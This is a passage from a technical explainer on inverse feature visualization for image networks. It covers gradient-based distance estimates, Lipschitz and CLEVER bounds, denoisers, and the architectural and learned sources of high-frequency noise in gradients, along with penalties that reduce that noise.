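This statement about distance is true but weak. Karimi and colleagues give the example x² + 3 sin² x, which satisfies the condition with μ = 1/32. Its negative has a single peak, at zero. The size of the slope is 1.57 at x = 0.2 and 1.55 at x = 2.2, so the second point has a slightly smaller slope even though it is eleven times as far from the peak. The error bound places both points within about 50 of the peak, and the maximum curvature of 8 places both at least 0.19 away.

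Networks don't satisfy the condition over the whole space of images, because it implies that every stationary point is a global optimum. Karimi and colleagues point out that deep networks typically have non-optimal stationary points in training, and the same objection applies when optimizing an image. A single image that switches a feature off violates the condition, since its gradient is zero and its activation is not the maximum. The condition may still hold in some neighbourhood of a peak, which Karimi and colleagues note can be much larger than the one in which the objective is strongly concave. But to use the bound, one has to know μ and that the image is inside the neighbourhood.

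For functions with sharp edges, *subgradients* replace the gradient. At an edge, they include the slopes on both sides and every slope in between. *Error bounds, quadratic growth, and linear convergence of proximal methods* (2016) relates error bounds on the length of the shortest subgradient to how fast the function grows away from its optimum. For −|v − 5|, the shortest subgradient has length 0 at the peak and length 1 everywhere else, so its length shows whether v is at the peak but not how far away the peak is.

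### Dividing by the curvature

If the trouble is that the gradient mixes curvature with distance, the obvious remedy is to divide the curvature out. This is the *Newton step*:

v* − v ≈ −H⁻¹ ∇f(v)

The Newton step, which is the gradient divided by the size of the curvature, leads exactly to the top of a quadratic peak. At the origin in the toy case, it gives the correct distance for both features. Feature 1 has a gradient of 10 and a curvature of 100, so the distance is 10/100 = 0.1. Feature 2 has a gradient of 5 and a curvature of 1, so the distance is 5/1 = 5. A change of units doesn't matter, because the step changes in the same way as the image.

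Grad-IFV can't simply switch to Newton steps. For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, the Hessian has over 22 billion entries. Yu and Gao mention methods that avoid computing the full Hessian by using only its products with a vector, so size alone may not rule out Newton steps. The larger problem is that each target objective has its own Hessian. The Newton step therefore uses the inverse of a matrix that depends on the features' weights, so the problem is no longer linear and one singular value decomposition can't solve it. Where a ReLU network is exactly linear, the Hessian is zero and has no inverse. Far from a peak, the step may also lead to a saddle point or a trough.

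A cruder way to find the distance is to run the ascent and measure how far the image moves. Reinbold and Westermann's re-optimization test used a similar method. On GoogLeNet, each run took about 0.7 seconds, so trying all 512 channels of a layer would take around six minutes per image. That would cover only single channels, because the possible mixtures of channels are endless. The ascent may also end at a peak other than the nearest one, as sometimes happened in their test.

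The height of the peak can stand in for the curvature. On a round quadratic peak, the gap in height is half the curvature times the squared distance, and the gradient is the curvature times the distance. Dividing one by the other removes the curvature:

d = 2 (f* − f(v)) / ‖∇f(v)‖

Both toy features have peaks of height 0, and their values at the origin are −0.5 and −12.5. The formula therefore gives distances of 2 × 0.5/10 = 0.1 and 2 × 12.5/5 = 5. If the curvature differs between directions, the formula gives only a lower limit on the distance. Using it on a network requires knowing the height of each feature's peak, and a feature with many peaks has no single peak height.

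### Lower bounds from the gap in value

The difference in the objective's value between the image and a peak gives a lower limit on the distance between them under much weaker conditions. If the objective never changes by more than K per unit of distance, a peak that is higher by Δ must be at least Δ/K away. The smallest such K is the objective's *Lipschitz constant*. If the objective is differentiable, this constant is the largest gradient length anywhere in the area under consideration, so the gradient at the image alone does not determine it.

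Within a distance of 5 from the origin, the steepest slope is 510 for toy feature 1 and 10 for toy feature 2. Dividing the gaps of 0.5 and 12.5 by these slopes gives lower limits of about 0.001 and 1.25 on the distance to the optimum. These limits are far below the true distances of 0.1 and 5, but they rank the two features correctly.

Researchers who study adversarial examples use this kind of bound to work out how far an image must move before the classifier assigns it to another class. Δ is easy to find here because two classes have equal scores at the boundary between them, so Δ is the difference between their scores at the image. Inverse feature visualization has no known target score, since nobody knows in advance how high a peak is.

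The CLEVER score is an attempt to estimate the bound for large networks. The algorithm, from *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018), draws batches of random points from a ball of radius R around the image, computes the length of the gradient of the score difference at each point, and keeps the largest length in each batch. It then fits an extreme value distribution to these maxima to estimate the largest gradient length in the ball. The CLEVER score is the gap divided by this estimate, or R if R is smaller.

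Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, constructed a case in which the score is badly wrong. Every pixel value is rounded to one of 255 levels before it reaches an ordinary, fragile network. Rounding this finely hardly changes what the network computes, so the network remains fragile. But the rounding function is flat except at the jumps between levels, and a random point almost never falls on a jump. Every sampled gradient is therefore zero, and CLEVER gives the network a high robustness score.

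The bound assumes a Lipschitz function, and a staircase isn't one, so Goodfellow replaced each jump with a very steep, very narrow ramp. The function is then Lipschitz, and narrowing the ramps can make the chance of sampling a nonzero gradient arbitrarily small. He added that the failure can also occur without a deliberately built staircase, because sigmoid units can saturate so strongly that a computer rounds their gradient to zero, which CLEVER does not detect.

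Weng, Zhang and colleagues, who invented the score, replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018). They argued that the score is a tool for designers who know how their network processes its input. Such a designer can ignore the rounding in the backward pass, since the rounded image is almost the same as the original. They tested this with a 121-layer DenseNet on 100 photographs, after reducing the colour depth from 8 bits to 3 or applying JPEG compression. For the network's second-ranked class, CLEVER was 0.142 without a transformation, 0.102 with the reduced colour depth and 0.115 with JPEG, so the transformations no longer made the network appear more robust. They also said that CLEVER avoids some saturation by using the raw class scores, and that sampling many points helps it to escape small flat areas.

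This is a reasonable defence of CLEVER as a tool, but it doesn't show that the gradient norm measures distance. The fix works only if someone knows where the flat part is and replaces the network's true gradient with a more useful one.

Weng and colleagues also derived a version of the bound that uses curvature. With γ for the gap in value, b for the gradient length at the image and a for the largest curvature in the ball, the nearest change of class is at least

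(−b + √(b² + 2aγ)) / a

away, or at least R if that is smaller. They compared the two versions on a small network with smooth activations. For the least likely class, the average score was 0.057 without the curvature and 0.051 with it, while an adversarial attack needed an average change of 0.310. The estimates were thus between five and six times smaller than the distance at which an attack succeeded, and the extra information about curvature did not narrow the gap in this case.

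### Networks whose output is a distance

One can fix the Lipschitz constant in advance instead of estimating it afterwards. The output of a *1-Lipschitz* network never changes by more than the distance the input moves. In *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2022) impose this limit on each layer and train the network with a loss based on optimal transport, the theory of the most efficient way to move one distribution onto another. With two classes, the sign of the output f(v) decides the class.

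They prove that, for a network that minimizes this loss and classes that don't touch, the point

v − f(v) ∇f(v)

lies exactly on the boundary between the classes, provided that the loss's margin parameter is less than twice the gap between the classes. It is also the nearest adversarial example. The gradient has length one, so the distance to the boundary is |f(v)|. They illustrate this with a network that separates two snowflake-shaped curves, one inside the other, and the computed points do land on the boundary. Their experiments suggest that the result probably also holds for classes that overlap.

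Similarly, a map that gives the distance to the coast at every point has a slope of 1 both a metre from the shore and a hundred kilometres inland, so the distance can be read only from the map's value. The size of the gradient therefore contains no information about distance in the networks where distance is easiest to read from the output.

The distance is also to a class boundary, not to the peak of a feature. If the gradient had length one everywhere, Grad-IFV would have no stationary point to find. However, the proof covers only images from the training distribution, and Serrurier and colleagues ran gradient ascent on the class scores of such a network. The resulting images showed recognizable goldfish and butterflies, while those from an ordinary network of the same type were noisy.

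On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the constrained network classified 67% of images correctly, compared with 75% for the ordinary network. Doubling the number of parameters raised the constrained network's accuracy to 70%. The constrained network also took three to six times as long to train as the ordinary one. Following the gradient from one class to another gave less convincing pictures on ImageNet than on simpler datasets, perhaps because it is hard to define the transport between every pair of 1,000 classes.

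### Denoisers

Image denoisers are another case in which a gradient, suitably scaled, gives a displacement. Take a clean image u, add independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every pixel, and call the result v. If p(v) is the probability density of such noisy images, Tweedie's formula gives the average of all the clean images that could have produced v:

E[u | v] = v + σ² ∇ log p(v)

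The correction σ² ∇ log p(v) is a displacement in pixel space with the right length and direction to take the noisy image v to the average of the clean images that could have produced it. A denoising network trained to minimize squared error approximates this average, so subtracting its input from its output estimates the displacement. The formula works because the noise level σ is known and supplies the scale that the gradient alone lacks.

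The displacement leads to an average of clean images, which need not be a clean image itself. Suppose the only clean "images" are the numbers −1 and 1, which are equally likely, and the noisy value is 0. The average is 0, so the displacement is zero, even though the nearest clean value is one unit away. The average is also unrelated to any particular feature, so a denoiser that can estimate how far a picture is from typical clean pictures still can't estimate how far it is from the picture that most strongly activates a stripe detector.

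### Learning a better landscape

Some researchers accept that gradients are a poor guide far from the optimum and have tried to change the space they search. In *Landscape Learning for Neural Network Inversion*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2023) place a second network in front of the one they want to invert. The second network maps a new variable z to an input v, and gradient descent adjusts z instead of v. The original network stays unchanged.

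Training the mapping network alternates between two steps. The first runs gradient descent on z for many examples and stores every point along the way. The second picks stored points at random and adjusts the mapping to lower the loss at those points. The aim is a low loss at every step of the descent, including the early ones. Training took between an hour and a day on four graphics processors.

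The main test was to find the input that makes StyleGAN, a network that generates photographs of faces, reproduce a given photograph. Two steps in the new space matched or beat twenty in the original space. After 2,000 steps, the loss was still 15% lower than without the mapping, and 10% lower for photographs of cats, which the mapping was not trained on. In a test that reconstructed human poses, the final improvements were 19% and 11%.

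L-BFGS, the optimizer that estimates curvature, tends to work well on smooth objectives. In the original space, it failed to converge for around 18% of the faces. In the new space, it reached a loss of 2.24 after ten steps, while Adam reached 3.50 there and 4.88 in the original space. These results also support the claim that the new landscape is smoother.

It is less clear how much of the gain comes from learning about faces. With 200 steps, the improvement was 30% on faces, 17% on pictures of container ships and 7% on pure noise, so the mapping learns something specific to its training images. A mapping network with random weights also helped slightly in three of four comparisons. Liu and colleagues write that this random network consistently beat the baseline, but in their results it did worse on faces after 200 steps, with a loss of 2.72 against 2.57.

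For feature visualization, such a mapping could shorten the path from a displaced image to a peak, but they did not try this. It would not make Grad-IFV a measure of distance, since a gradient with respect to z has all the problems of a gradient with respect to v. Some peaks may also be unreachable, because nothing guarantees that the mapping can produce every input.

### Searching across the edges of ReLU regions

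Yu and Gao deal with the edges in ReLU networks. Ordinary gradients can't show what would happen if a unit that is off were on, so their method, *activation-descent regularization*, gives each hidden unit its own adjustable switch, a number between 0 and 1. The search uses a copy of the network in which smooth functions of the switches replace the ReLUs. The gradient with respect to a switch then indicates whether turning that unit on or off would improve the objective.

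The switches may now not match the image, because a switch can be on while the image leaves the unit off. To discourage this, a penalty grows with the distance between the image and the edge at which the unit would change state, and its gradient moves the image straight towards that edge. Yu and Gao compute this distance by dividing the unit's input by the length of that input's gradient, which is exact for a linear function. The gradient's length therefore helps to measure a distance here, but only when combined with the input's value, and the distance is to the edge of a region rather than to the optimum.

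They tested the method mostly on adversarial attacks. The standard attack, projected gradient descent, takes repeated gradient steps while keeping the image close to the original. Against a handwritten-digit classifier trained to resist such attacks, it succeeded for 4.92% of the images, while the new method succeeded for 27.93%. The two did about equally well against ordinarily trained classifiers. They also maximized the output of networks with random weights. This is close to feature visualization, but without images. On the largest of these networks, the full method reached values 2% to 6% higher than the alternatives and partial versions of the method.

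Each step takes longer because there are more variables to adjust. On the digit classifier, a step took about 17 times as long as with projected gradient descent. On an ImageNet classifier, it took about six times as long, even though Yu and Gao gave switches only to units in the last layer.

They did not build feature visualizations with it either. A search that finds higher activations could help Grad-IFV, but it may not produce clearer pictures, because a method that is better at finding adversarial patterns could easily add more noise to a visualization.

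## Where does the high-frequency noise come from?

The noise has at least three sources. Taking a derivative magnifies anything in the network's output that varies quickly. Layers that shrink the image leave a grid-like pattern in the gradient. Trained networks also respond to fine patterns that people can't see in photographs, because those patterns help tell the classes apart. Good evidence supports all three, but only the third gives a reason to care about what the noise contains.

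### Differentiation magnifies ripples

Suppose a feature's activation depends on a single pixel value v, between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and consists of a broad hill with a fine ripple on top:

f(v) = −5 (v − 0.5)² + 0.01 sin(1000 v)

The hill rises by 1.25 between a black pixel and a mid-grey one. The ripple changes the activation by at most 0.01 in either direction, which nobody would notice in a graph of f. The derivative is

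f′(v) = −10 (v − 0.5) + 10 cos(1000 v)

Here the ripple contributes up to 10 to the gradient, twice the hill's maximum of 5, even though it is 125 times smaller than the hill in the activation.

Gradient ascent from a black pixel with very small steps stops at v ≈ 0.002, where the downward slope of the ripple cancels the upward slope of the hill. The activation has risen by about 0.02 out of a possible 1.26, and the pixel still looks black. Every ripple has its own local maximum, so there are about 159 places between black and white where the ascent can get stuck.

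A wave A sin(2πωv), which completes ω cycles per unit of pixel value, has the derivative 2πωA cos(2πωv). Differentiation therefore multiplies each wave's amplitude by 2πω, a factor that grows with frequency. Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025) apply this to classifiers in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*. They write the logarithm of a class's probability as a sum of waves in the pixel values and prove that the gradient acts as a *high-pass filter*, which amplifies high frequencies relative to low ones. They study heatmaps that show which pixels a decision depends on, but many of these heatmaps use the same kind of gradient as feature visualization.

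They also prove that averaging over randomly perturbed copies of an image acts as a *low-pass filter*. The proof relies on the fact that the Fourier transform of a probability density falls towards zero at high frequencies. SmoothGrad, a popular heatmap method, combines the two filters. It adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the image many times and averages the gradients. This multiplies a wave of frequency ω by

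2πω e^(−2π²σ²ω²)

The derivative contributes the factor 2πω, which grows with frequency, and the averaging contributes the exponential, which shrinks. Their product is small at low and high frequencies and largest at ω = 1/(2πσ), so SmoothGrad is a *band-pass filter*. With σ = 0.003, which is less than one brightness step on a normal display, the ripple's slope in the example falls from 10 to 0.11 and the hill's slope doesn't change. Two pixels that contribute equally to a decision, but at different frequencies, can swap ranks in the heatmap when σ changes.

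Mehrpanah and colleagues focus on a variant that squares the gradients before averaging them. They give its filter as ‖ω‖² e^(−8π²σ²‖ω‖²), which doesn't work for the ripple. The ripple's squared slope, 100 cos²(1000v), is never negative, so the noisy copies can't cancel each other, and their average approaches 50 as σ grows. Under the formula, the average should almost vanish. Their derivation in effect smooths the gradient before squaring it, but this method squares first. The band-pass description is correct for plain SmoothGrad.

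All these frequencies are input-space frequencies, which Mehrpanah and colleagues warn against confusing with spatial frequencies. A ripple in the output can explain why the gradient is large and erratic and why the ascent gets stuck, but it can't on its own explain why the resulting picture is full of tiny patterns, since an output can ripple even when every image is uniformly grey. However, Mehrpanah and colleagues report that features with a high spatial frequency are more likely to have a high input-space frequency.

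### Checkerboards from strided convolutions

A more direct cause of the fine patterns is the way classifiers shrink an image. A convolutional layer can do this by moving its filter two positions at a time instead of one. The number of positions the filter moves each time is called the *stride*.

Take a one-dimensional image, a filter three pixels wide and a stride of 2. The filter covers pixels 0, 1 and 2, then pixels 2, 3 and 4, then pixels 4, 5 and 6. Away from the border, every even-numbered pixel contributes to two outputs and every odd-numbered pixel to one. On the way back, backpropagation gives each pixel the sum of the gradients of its outputs, each multiplied by the corresponding filter weight. If all the weights and all the incoming gradients are 1, the pixels receive

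2, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, …

Whenever a filter's width isn't a multiple of its stride, some pixels receive more gradient than others. Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016) call this uneven overlap in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*. In two dimensions the horizontal and vertical patterns multiply, so some pixels receive four times as much gradient as others, in a checkerboard pattern that repeats every two pixels.

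More layers add coarser patterns. If the gradient 2, 1, 2, 1 passes back through another layer of the same kind, it becomes

3, 2, 3, 1, 3, 2, 3, 1, …

which repeats every four pixels. A real layer has many filters with different weights, and their patterns could in principle cancel. Odena and colleagues found that stacked layers more often compound the problem. They were mainly studying networks that generate images, in which a *deconvolution* layer performs the same operation forwards that backpropagation performs on its way back through a convolution. Checkerboards appeared in the output of these generators even before training, when the weights were still random.

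Making the filter's width a multiple of the stride removes the uneven overlap, but the pattern can remain. A filter two pixels wide with a stride of 2 and the weights 3 and 1 produces the gradient 3, 1, 3, 1. Odena and colleagues found that generators with even overlap often learned weights that caused similar, though milder, patterns.

They also showed that these patterns carry over from the gradient into images. DeepDream, for example, changes an image to strengthen whatever a network detects in it. Its artefacts were severe when it applied the network at the same position in every step, and weaker when the position changed between steps. The patterns also appeared in images from generative adversarial networks, in which a generator learns to make images by following the gradient of a second network, the discriminator. The generator's images showed strong patterns that repeated every two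 pixels when the discriminator's first layer had a stride of 2, but only very mild patterns when that layer was an ordinary convolution.

### Sparse gradients from max-pooling

Max-pooling also shrinks an image, typically by keeping only the highest value in each two-by-two block. Only that value affects the output, so backpropagation sends the block's whole gradient to its position and zero to the other three. Average-pooling would send a quarter of the gradient to each of the four positions.

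| Values in the block | Gradient after max-pooling | Gradient after average-pooling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.9 | 0, 1 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| 0.1, 0.5 | 0, 0 | 0.25, 0.25 |

In max-pooling, the highest value can be in a different corner of each block, so the resulting pattern is less regular than a checkerboard. Odena and colleagues believe that max-pooling causes the disorganised noise that appears alongside the checkerboards in DeepDream images.

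Max-pooling also makes the gradient change abruptly as the image changes. If the 0.5 in the block rises above 0.9, the block's whole gradient moves to that corner. Max-pooling can therefore cause both fine spatial patterns in the gradient and rapid changes from one image to the next.

### Measurements in trained and untrained networks

Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2024), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, measured the high-frequency content of gradients in classifiers trained on ImageNet. They computed the Fourier transform of the gradient, averaged the strengths of all waves with the same spatial frequency, and fitted a straight line to the averages. The more steeply the line falls, the less high-frequency content the gradient has.

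As the gradient of a ResNet50, a widely used convolutional network, passed back from the prediction to the image, its frequency spectrum became flatter at each max-pooling operation and changed little in the layers between. An untrained ResNet50 showed a similar trend, so this part of the noise can't come from anything the network has learned. Replacing max-pooling with average-pooling clearly reduced the gradient's high-frequency content but didn't eliminate it.

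This experiment can't separate the effect of max-pooling from that of the stride, because the network with average-pooling had also lost its strided convolutions. Muzellec and colleagues also caution that the slopes before and after a change of image size are not comparable, which makes the jumps hard to interpret. Comparing the same layer in different networks avoids that problem.

The results for VGG16, an older convolutional network, are more convincing because its convolutions all have a stride of 1 and only max-pooling shrinks the image. Max-pooling again increased the high-frequency content, while average-pooling reduced it to below the level after the convolutions. In the trained VGG16, the convolutions smoothed the gradient somewhat between pooling operations. The untrained version had slightly more high-frequency content than the trained one, so training didn't add to it here.

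Setting the stride of VGG16's max-pooling to 1, so that the blocks overlap and the image doesn't shrink, reduced the high-frequency content. A stride of 4 was not noticeably worse than a stride of 2. Shrinking the image therefore contributes to the problem, along with keeping only the maximum.

### Filtering the gradient for heatmaps

If the high frequencies in the gradient are only noise, removing them should improve heatmaps. Muzellec and colleagues tested this with FORGrad ("Fourier reparation of the gradients"), which removes all spatial frequencies above a cut-off from the gradient before computing the heatmap. They chose the cut-off separately for each network and heatmap method using 1,280 photographs, then tested the result on other photographs.

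The main measure was *faithfulness*, the difference between a deletion score and an insertion score. The deletion test removes pixels from a photograph in the order of importance given by the heatmap, and the insertion test adds them to a blank image in the same order. Each score summarizes how the predicted probability changes along the way. A good heatmap makes the probability fall quickly during deletion and rise quickly during insertion.

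The table shows faithfulness before and after filtering for three networks. ConvNeXt is a newer convolutional network. ViT is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and relates them to each other through a mechanism called attention.

| Heatmap method | ResNet50 | ConvNeXt | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.18 → 0.27 | −0.01 → 0.06 | 0.09 → 0.10 |
| Gradient times pixel value | 0.20 → 0.26 | 0.05 → 0.06 | 0.16 → 0.16 |
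| Integrated gradients | 0.24 → 0.31 | 0.11 → 0.07 | 0.19 → 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 → 0.37 | 0.02 → 0.05 | 0.11 → 0.17 |

Filtering helped ResNet50 most. Muzellec and colleagues write that it never reduces faithfulness, but on ConvNeXt it did so for integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a path from a blank image to the photograph. They attribute the smaller gains on ViT to the lack of max-pooling and strides in transformers, and suggest that another mechanism may be involved there. Max-pooling can't be the only architectural factor, though, because ConvNeXt has none and three of its four scores still improved.

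Smoothness alone doesn't raise a heatmap's faithfulness score. Muzellec and colleagues tested random heatmaps, and smooth blobs in random places scored −0.018, while the same values scattered over the image scored 0.041. Scores on another measure, which correlates a heatmap's values with the effect of removing random sets of pixels, hardly changed after filtering. Scattered maps do score higher on that measure, with 0.31 for the random scattered ones and 0.14 for the blobs.

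### Fine patterns that help classification

Some of the noise may still reflect what a network has learned. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that a classifier learns any pattern that improves its accuracy, and that "ears" are no more natural to it than an equally predictive pattern invisible to people.

Their definitions cover a problem with two classes, which have the labels c = 1 and c = −1. A feature h is any function that turns an image I into a number. It is *useful* if it correlates with the label:

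E[c · h(I)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is *robustly useful* if a correlation survives the worst change δ that an adversary may make to each image:

E[min c · h(I + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A *non-robust feature* is useful, but small changes can wipe out or reverse its correlation with the label.

To test whether networks learn such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled. For each photograph, they picked a class at random, changed the photograph slightly until a standard classifier assigned it to that class, and used that class as the label. A photograph of a dog might still look like a dog but have the label "cat", and only the slight change suggests a cat.

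A new classifier trained only on these images correctly classified 63.3% of normal test images on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, where guessing would give 10%. Accuracy on a simplified version of ImageNet was 87.9%. Classifiers trained on the original images reached 95.3% and 96.6%, respectively. If the changes were meaningless, the new classifier should have learned nothing about real cats.

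Visible features could have leaked into the random labels. Ilyas and colleagues cite Gabriel Goh, who found that such leakage could account for a small part of the accuracy. They also ran a stricter version, in which the new class depended on the old one, so that all dogs might be labeled "cat" and all cats "ship". A classifier that learned from the visible dogs would then call every real dog a cat. The accuracy was still 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the simplified ImageNet. The invisible changes evidently contain patterns that also occur in ordinary photographs and help to classify them.

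A simpler model in the same paper suggests why such patterns have large gradients. If the images of two classes follow Gaussian distributions with the same spread and opposite means, the best classifier weights each independent direction by its mean divided by its variance. Suppose that the two classes differ in two directions:

| Direction | Mean of each class | Standard deviation | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
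| A | ±1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | ±0.05 | 0.05 | 20 |

Both directions separate the classes equally well, but the gradient is twenty times larger along B, so a change of 0.1 along B has the same effect as a change of 2 along A. The output changes at a steady rate in both directions, so the larger gradient does not come from ripple.

Photographs vary much less at high spatial frequencies than at low ones. Like direction B, useful differences at high frequencies are likely to be small and need large weights. Those weights would put more high-frequency content into the gradient than photographs contain. Ilyas and colleagues do not make this connection to spatial frequency.

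### The frequencies of adversarial changes

*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) supports part of this idea. It found that the adversarial changes that fool an ordinarily trained network are spread evenly over all spatial frequencies, so they have much more high-frequency content than a photograph. In an image of 224 × 224 pixels, only about 6% of all waves have at most 28 cycles in each direction. A change with equal energy in every wave therefore has about 94% of its energy in finer detail, and it looks like noise.

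Blurring an image therefore doesn't remove the problem. The same paper found that removing high frequencies, such as by JPEG compression, doesn't make a network robust, because an adversary can use lower frequencies instead. *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (2021) similarly concludes that adversarial examples are neither a high-frequency nor a low-frequency phenomenon. *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (2024) describes the question as still under debate and locates the most important changes in the high-frequency parts of low-frequency bands.

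Researchers also disagree about what non-robust features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of them respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, rather than to quirks of the dataset. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether they should be called "features" at all. If they were as useful as natural image features, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone, and the paper examines whether it can.

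Some adversarial examples don't involve useful features. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial changes from which a new classifier learns nothing that carries over to normal images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases *adversarial bugs* and describes them as blind spots of one particular set of weights. Noise in a visualization could reflect either useful features or bugs of this kind, and we can't tell which by looking at the picture.

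### Artefact or property of the network?

Backpropagation computes the gradient correctly, although people often call the noise an artefact of the gradient. In the example with stride 2, brightening an even-numbered pixel raises the sum of the outputs twice as fast as brightening an odd-numbered one. The high activations of noisy visualizations are real for the same reason. Odena and colleagues describe the network as more sensitive to some pixels than others "for no good reason". They suspect that this may make adversarial examples worse, but did not investigate it.

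Muzellec and colleagues nevertheless consider the high frequencies uninformative, and support this with a further experiment. They removed high frequencies from the gradient and measured how much worse it then predicted the model's output after a small change to the image. The filtered gradient predicted the output nearly as well as the full one, even when they had removed almost all of its frequencies. A zero gradient, a shuffled gradient and random noise all gave clearly worse predictions. On ConvNeXt and ViT, the errors with the zero and shuffled gradients were about ten times larger than with the most heavily filtered gradient.

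What follows from this depends on the direction of δ, which the paper doesn't specify. Take four pixels in a row with the gradient (4, −2, 4, −2). This is the sum of a smooth part, (1, 1, 1, 1), and a checkerboard part, (3, −3, 3, −3). If a low-pass filter keeps only the smooth part, its predictions are as follows:

| Change to the pixels | Full gradient | Filtered gradient |
|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
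| (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1) | 1.2 | 0 |

The filter removes all information about how a checkerboard change affects the network's output, but none about a smooth change. Gradient ascent follows the gradient itself, so it makes the changes for which the high frequencies matter most. The experiment therefore supports using the filter to explain a decision about a photograph, but it does not show that high-frequency patterns have no effect on the output once an optimizer has put them into the image.

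The noise is a true property of the network's function, but much of it has little to do with what the network learned from photographs. The best evidence is that trained and untrained networks have similar spectra. The mislabelled training sets show that another part of the noise, of unknown size, does help the network classify. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that methods that force explanations to look natural hide features the network really uses, and they explicitly include feature visualization. This is a fair objection to treating a clean visualization as a complete account of a feature. It is a weaker reason to keep all of the noise, because the picture alone doesn't show which patterns are useful and which come from a stride of 2.

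### How the noise takes over the image

After T steps of gradient ascent, the image is

I_T = I₀ + η (g₀ + g₁ + … + g_(T−1))

where g_t is the gradient at step t. Any part of the gradient that keeps the same direction grows in proportion to T. A part that changes sign at random partly cancels and grows only in proportion to √T.

The checkerboard tends to persist because it depends on where the filters start, which stays the same throughout the ascent. Suppose the four pixels above start at mid-grey, 0.5, and their gradient stays at (4, −2, 4, −2). After 100 steps with η = 0.001, they are (0.9, 0.3, 0.9, 0.3). The smooth part of the gradient has brightened the row by 0.1 on average, which is hard to see next to the difference of 0.6 between neighbouring pixels. Shifting the network relative to the image between steps, as in the DeepDream example, makes the checkerboard land on different pixels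 and partly cancel.

In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues think strided convolutions and pooling play an important part in causing high-frequency noise, but they don't fully understand why the patterns form. One method they discuss for reducing the noise is filtering the gradient before it accumulates.

The same sensitivity can leave a large gradient at an image that looks almost right. This can happen when the ascent overshoots. The earlier example −½(100a² + b²) is steep along a and gentle along b. Starting from (0.1, 5) with a step size of 0.02, each step flips a between 0.1 and −0.1 and shrinks b by 2%. After 200 steps, b is below 0.09 and the image is only 0.13 from the peak, but the gradient still has a length of 10, almost all of it along a. If a is the strength of a faint checkerboard and b the shape of the object, a person would say the picture is finished. A smaller step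 size fixes this example, but in a real network it also slows progress in the gentle directions.

A large gradient can also appear after a successful ascent. Suppose the pixel in the ripple example has reached a local maximum close to 0.5, where the gradient is zero. Saving the image in an ordinary file rounds the pixel to one of 256 brightness levels, which can move it by up to 0.002. The change is invisible, but the slope can now be as large as 9. A smooth feature with the activation −5v², which is highest for a black pixel, has a slope of only −5 at the same grey. If a smaller gradient is taken to mean a better fit, the grey pixel now appears to fit this smooth feature better than the feature it was optimized for.

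## How do frequency penalties, gradient filtering and Fourier parameterizations reduce the noise?

The noise builds up over many steps of gradient ascent. A penalty reduces it by changing the objective, which moves the optimum to a smoother image. A preconditioner leaves the optimum where it is and changes the path that gradient ascent takes to reach it. A constraint excludes noisy images from the search. The choice of method also matters for inverse feature visualization, because Grad-IFV requires an image where the gradient of the original objective is close to zero.

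### Total variation and the α-norm

With a penalty R(I) of strength λ, the ascent maximizes

a(I) − λR(I)

At the new optimum, ∇a(I) = λ∇R(I). The activation could still rise there, but the penalty would rise faster.

Mahendran and Vedaldi used two penalties in their reconstructions. One of them, the α-norm penalty, sums |I_p|^α over all pixels, where I_p is a pixel's value minus the mean. With α = 6, doubling I_p multiplies that pixel's contribution to the penalty by 64, so the penalty hardly affects moderate values but suppresses extreme ones. It doesn't depend on how the pixels are arranged, so shuffling the pixels of a photograph turns it into noise without changing its α-norm.

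Total variation does depend on the arrangement, because it adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Rodríguez-Betancourt and Casasola-Murillo (2026), in *Hypersolid*, use the form

TV(I) = Σ |I_{i+1,j} − I_{i,j}| + |I_{i,j+1} − I_{i,j}|

where i and j are a pixel's row and column. Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, squares the two differences at each pixel, adds them and takes the square root. Mahendran and Vedaldi raise the same sum of squares to an adjustable power β/2, so β = 1 gives Flovik's version and β = 2 gives plain squared differences. The power affects what happens to edges, as a row of eight pixels shows:

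| Row of pixels | Sum of absolute differences | Sum of squared differences |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp edge: 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Even ramp from 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.14 |
| Alternating: 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 | 7 | 7 |

Penalizing the squared differences between neighbouring pixels blurs edges, because the penalty for a sharp edge is seven times that for a ramp that makes the same change in seven equal steps. Penalizing absolute differences gives the edge and the ramp the same penalty, but it still favours lower contrast, and it penalizes fur or printed text as much as noise of the same contrast.

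### Blurring the image

Yosinski and colleagues blur the image after a gradient step:

I ← blur(I + η∇a(I))

A Gaussian blur weakens each of the waves that make up the image. If the image is N pixels wide and the blur has a width of s pixels, it multiplies the strength of a wave with n cycles across the image by

b = exp(−2π²s²n²/N²)

A penalty can have the same effect as a blur. One gradient step of size η on the penalty ½μc², where c is the strength of the wave, multiplies c by 1 − ημ. The blur multiplies c by b, so the two match if μ = (1 − b)/η. Blurring at every step is therefore equivalent to a squared penalty with a separate weight for each frequency, as *Feature Visualization* points out.

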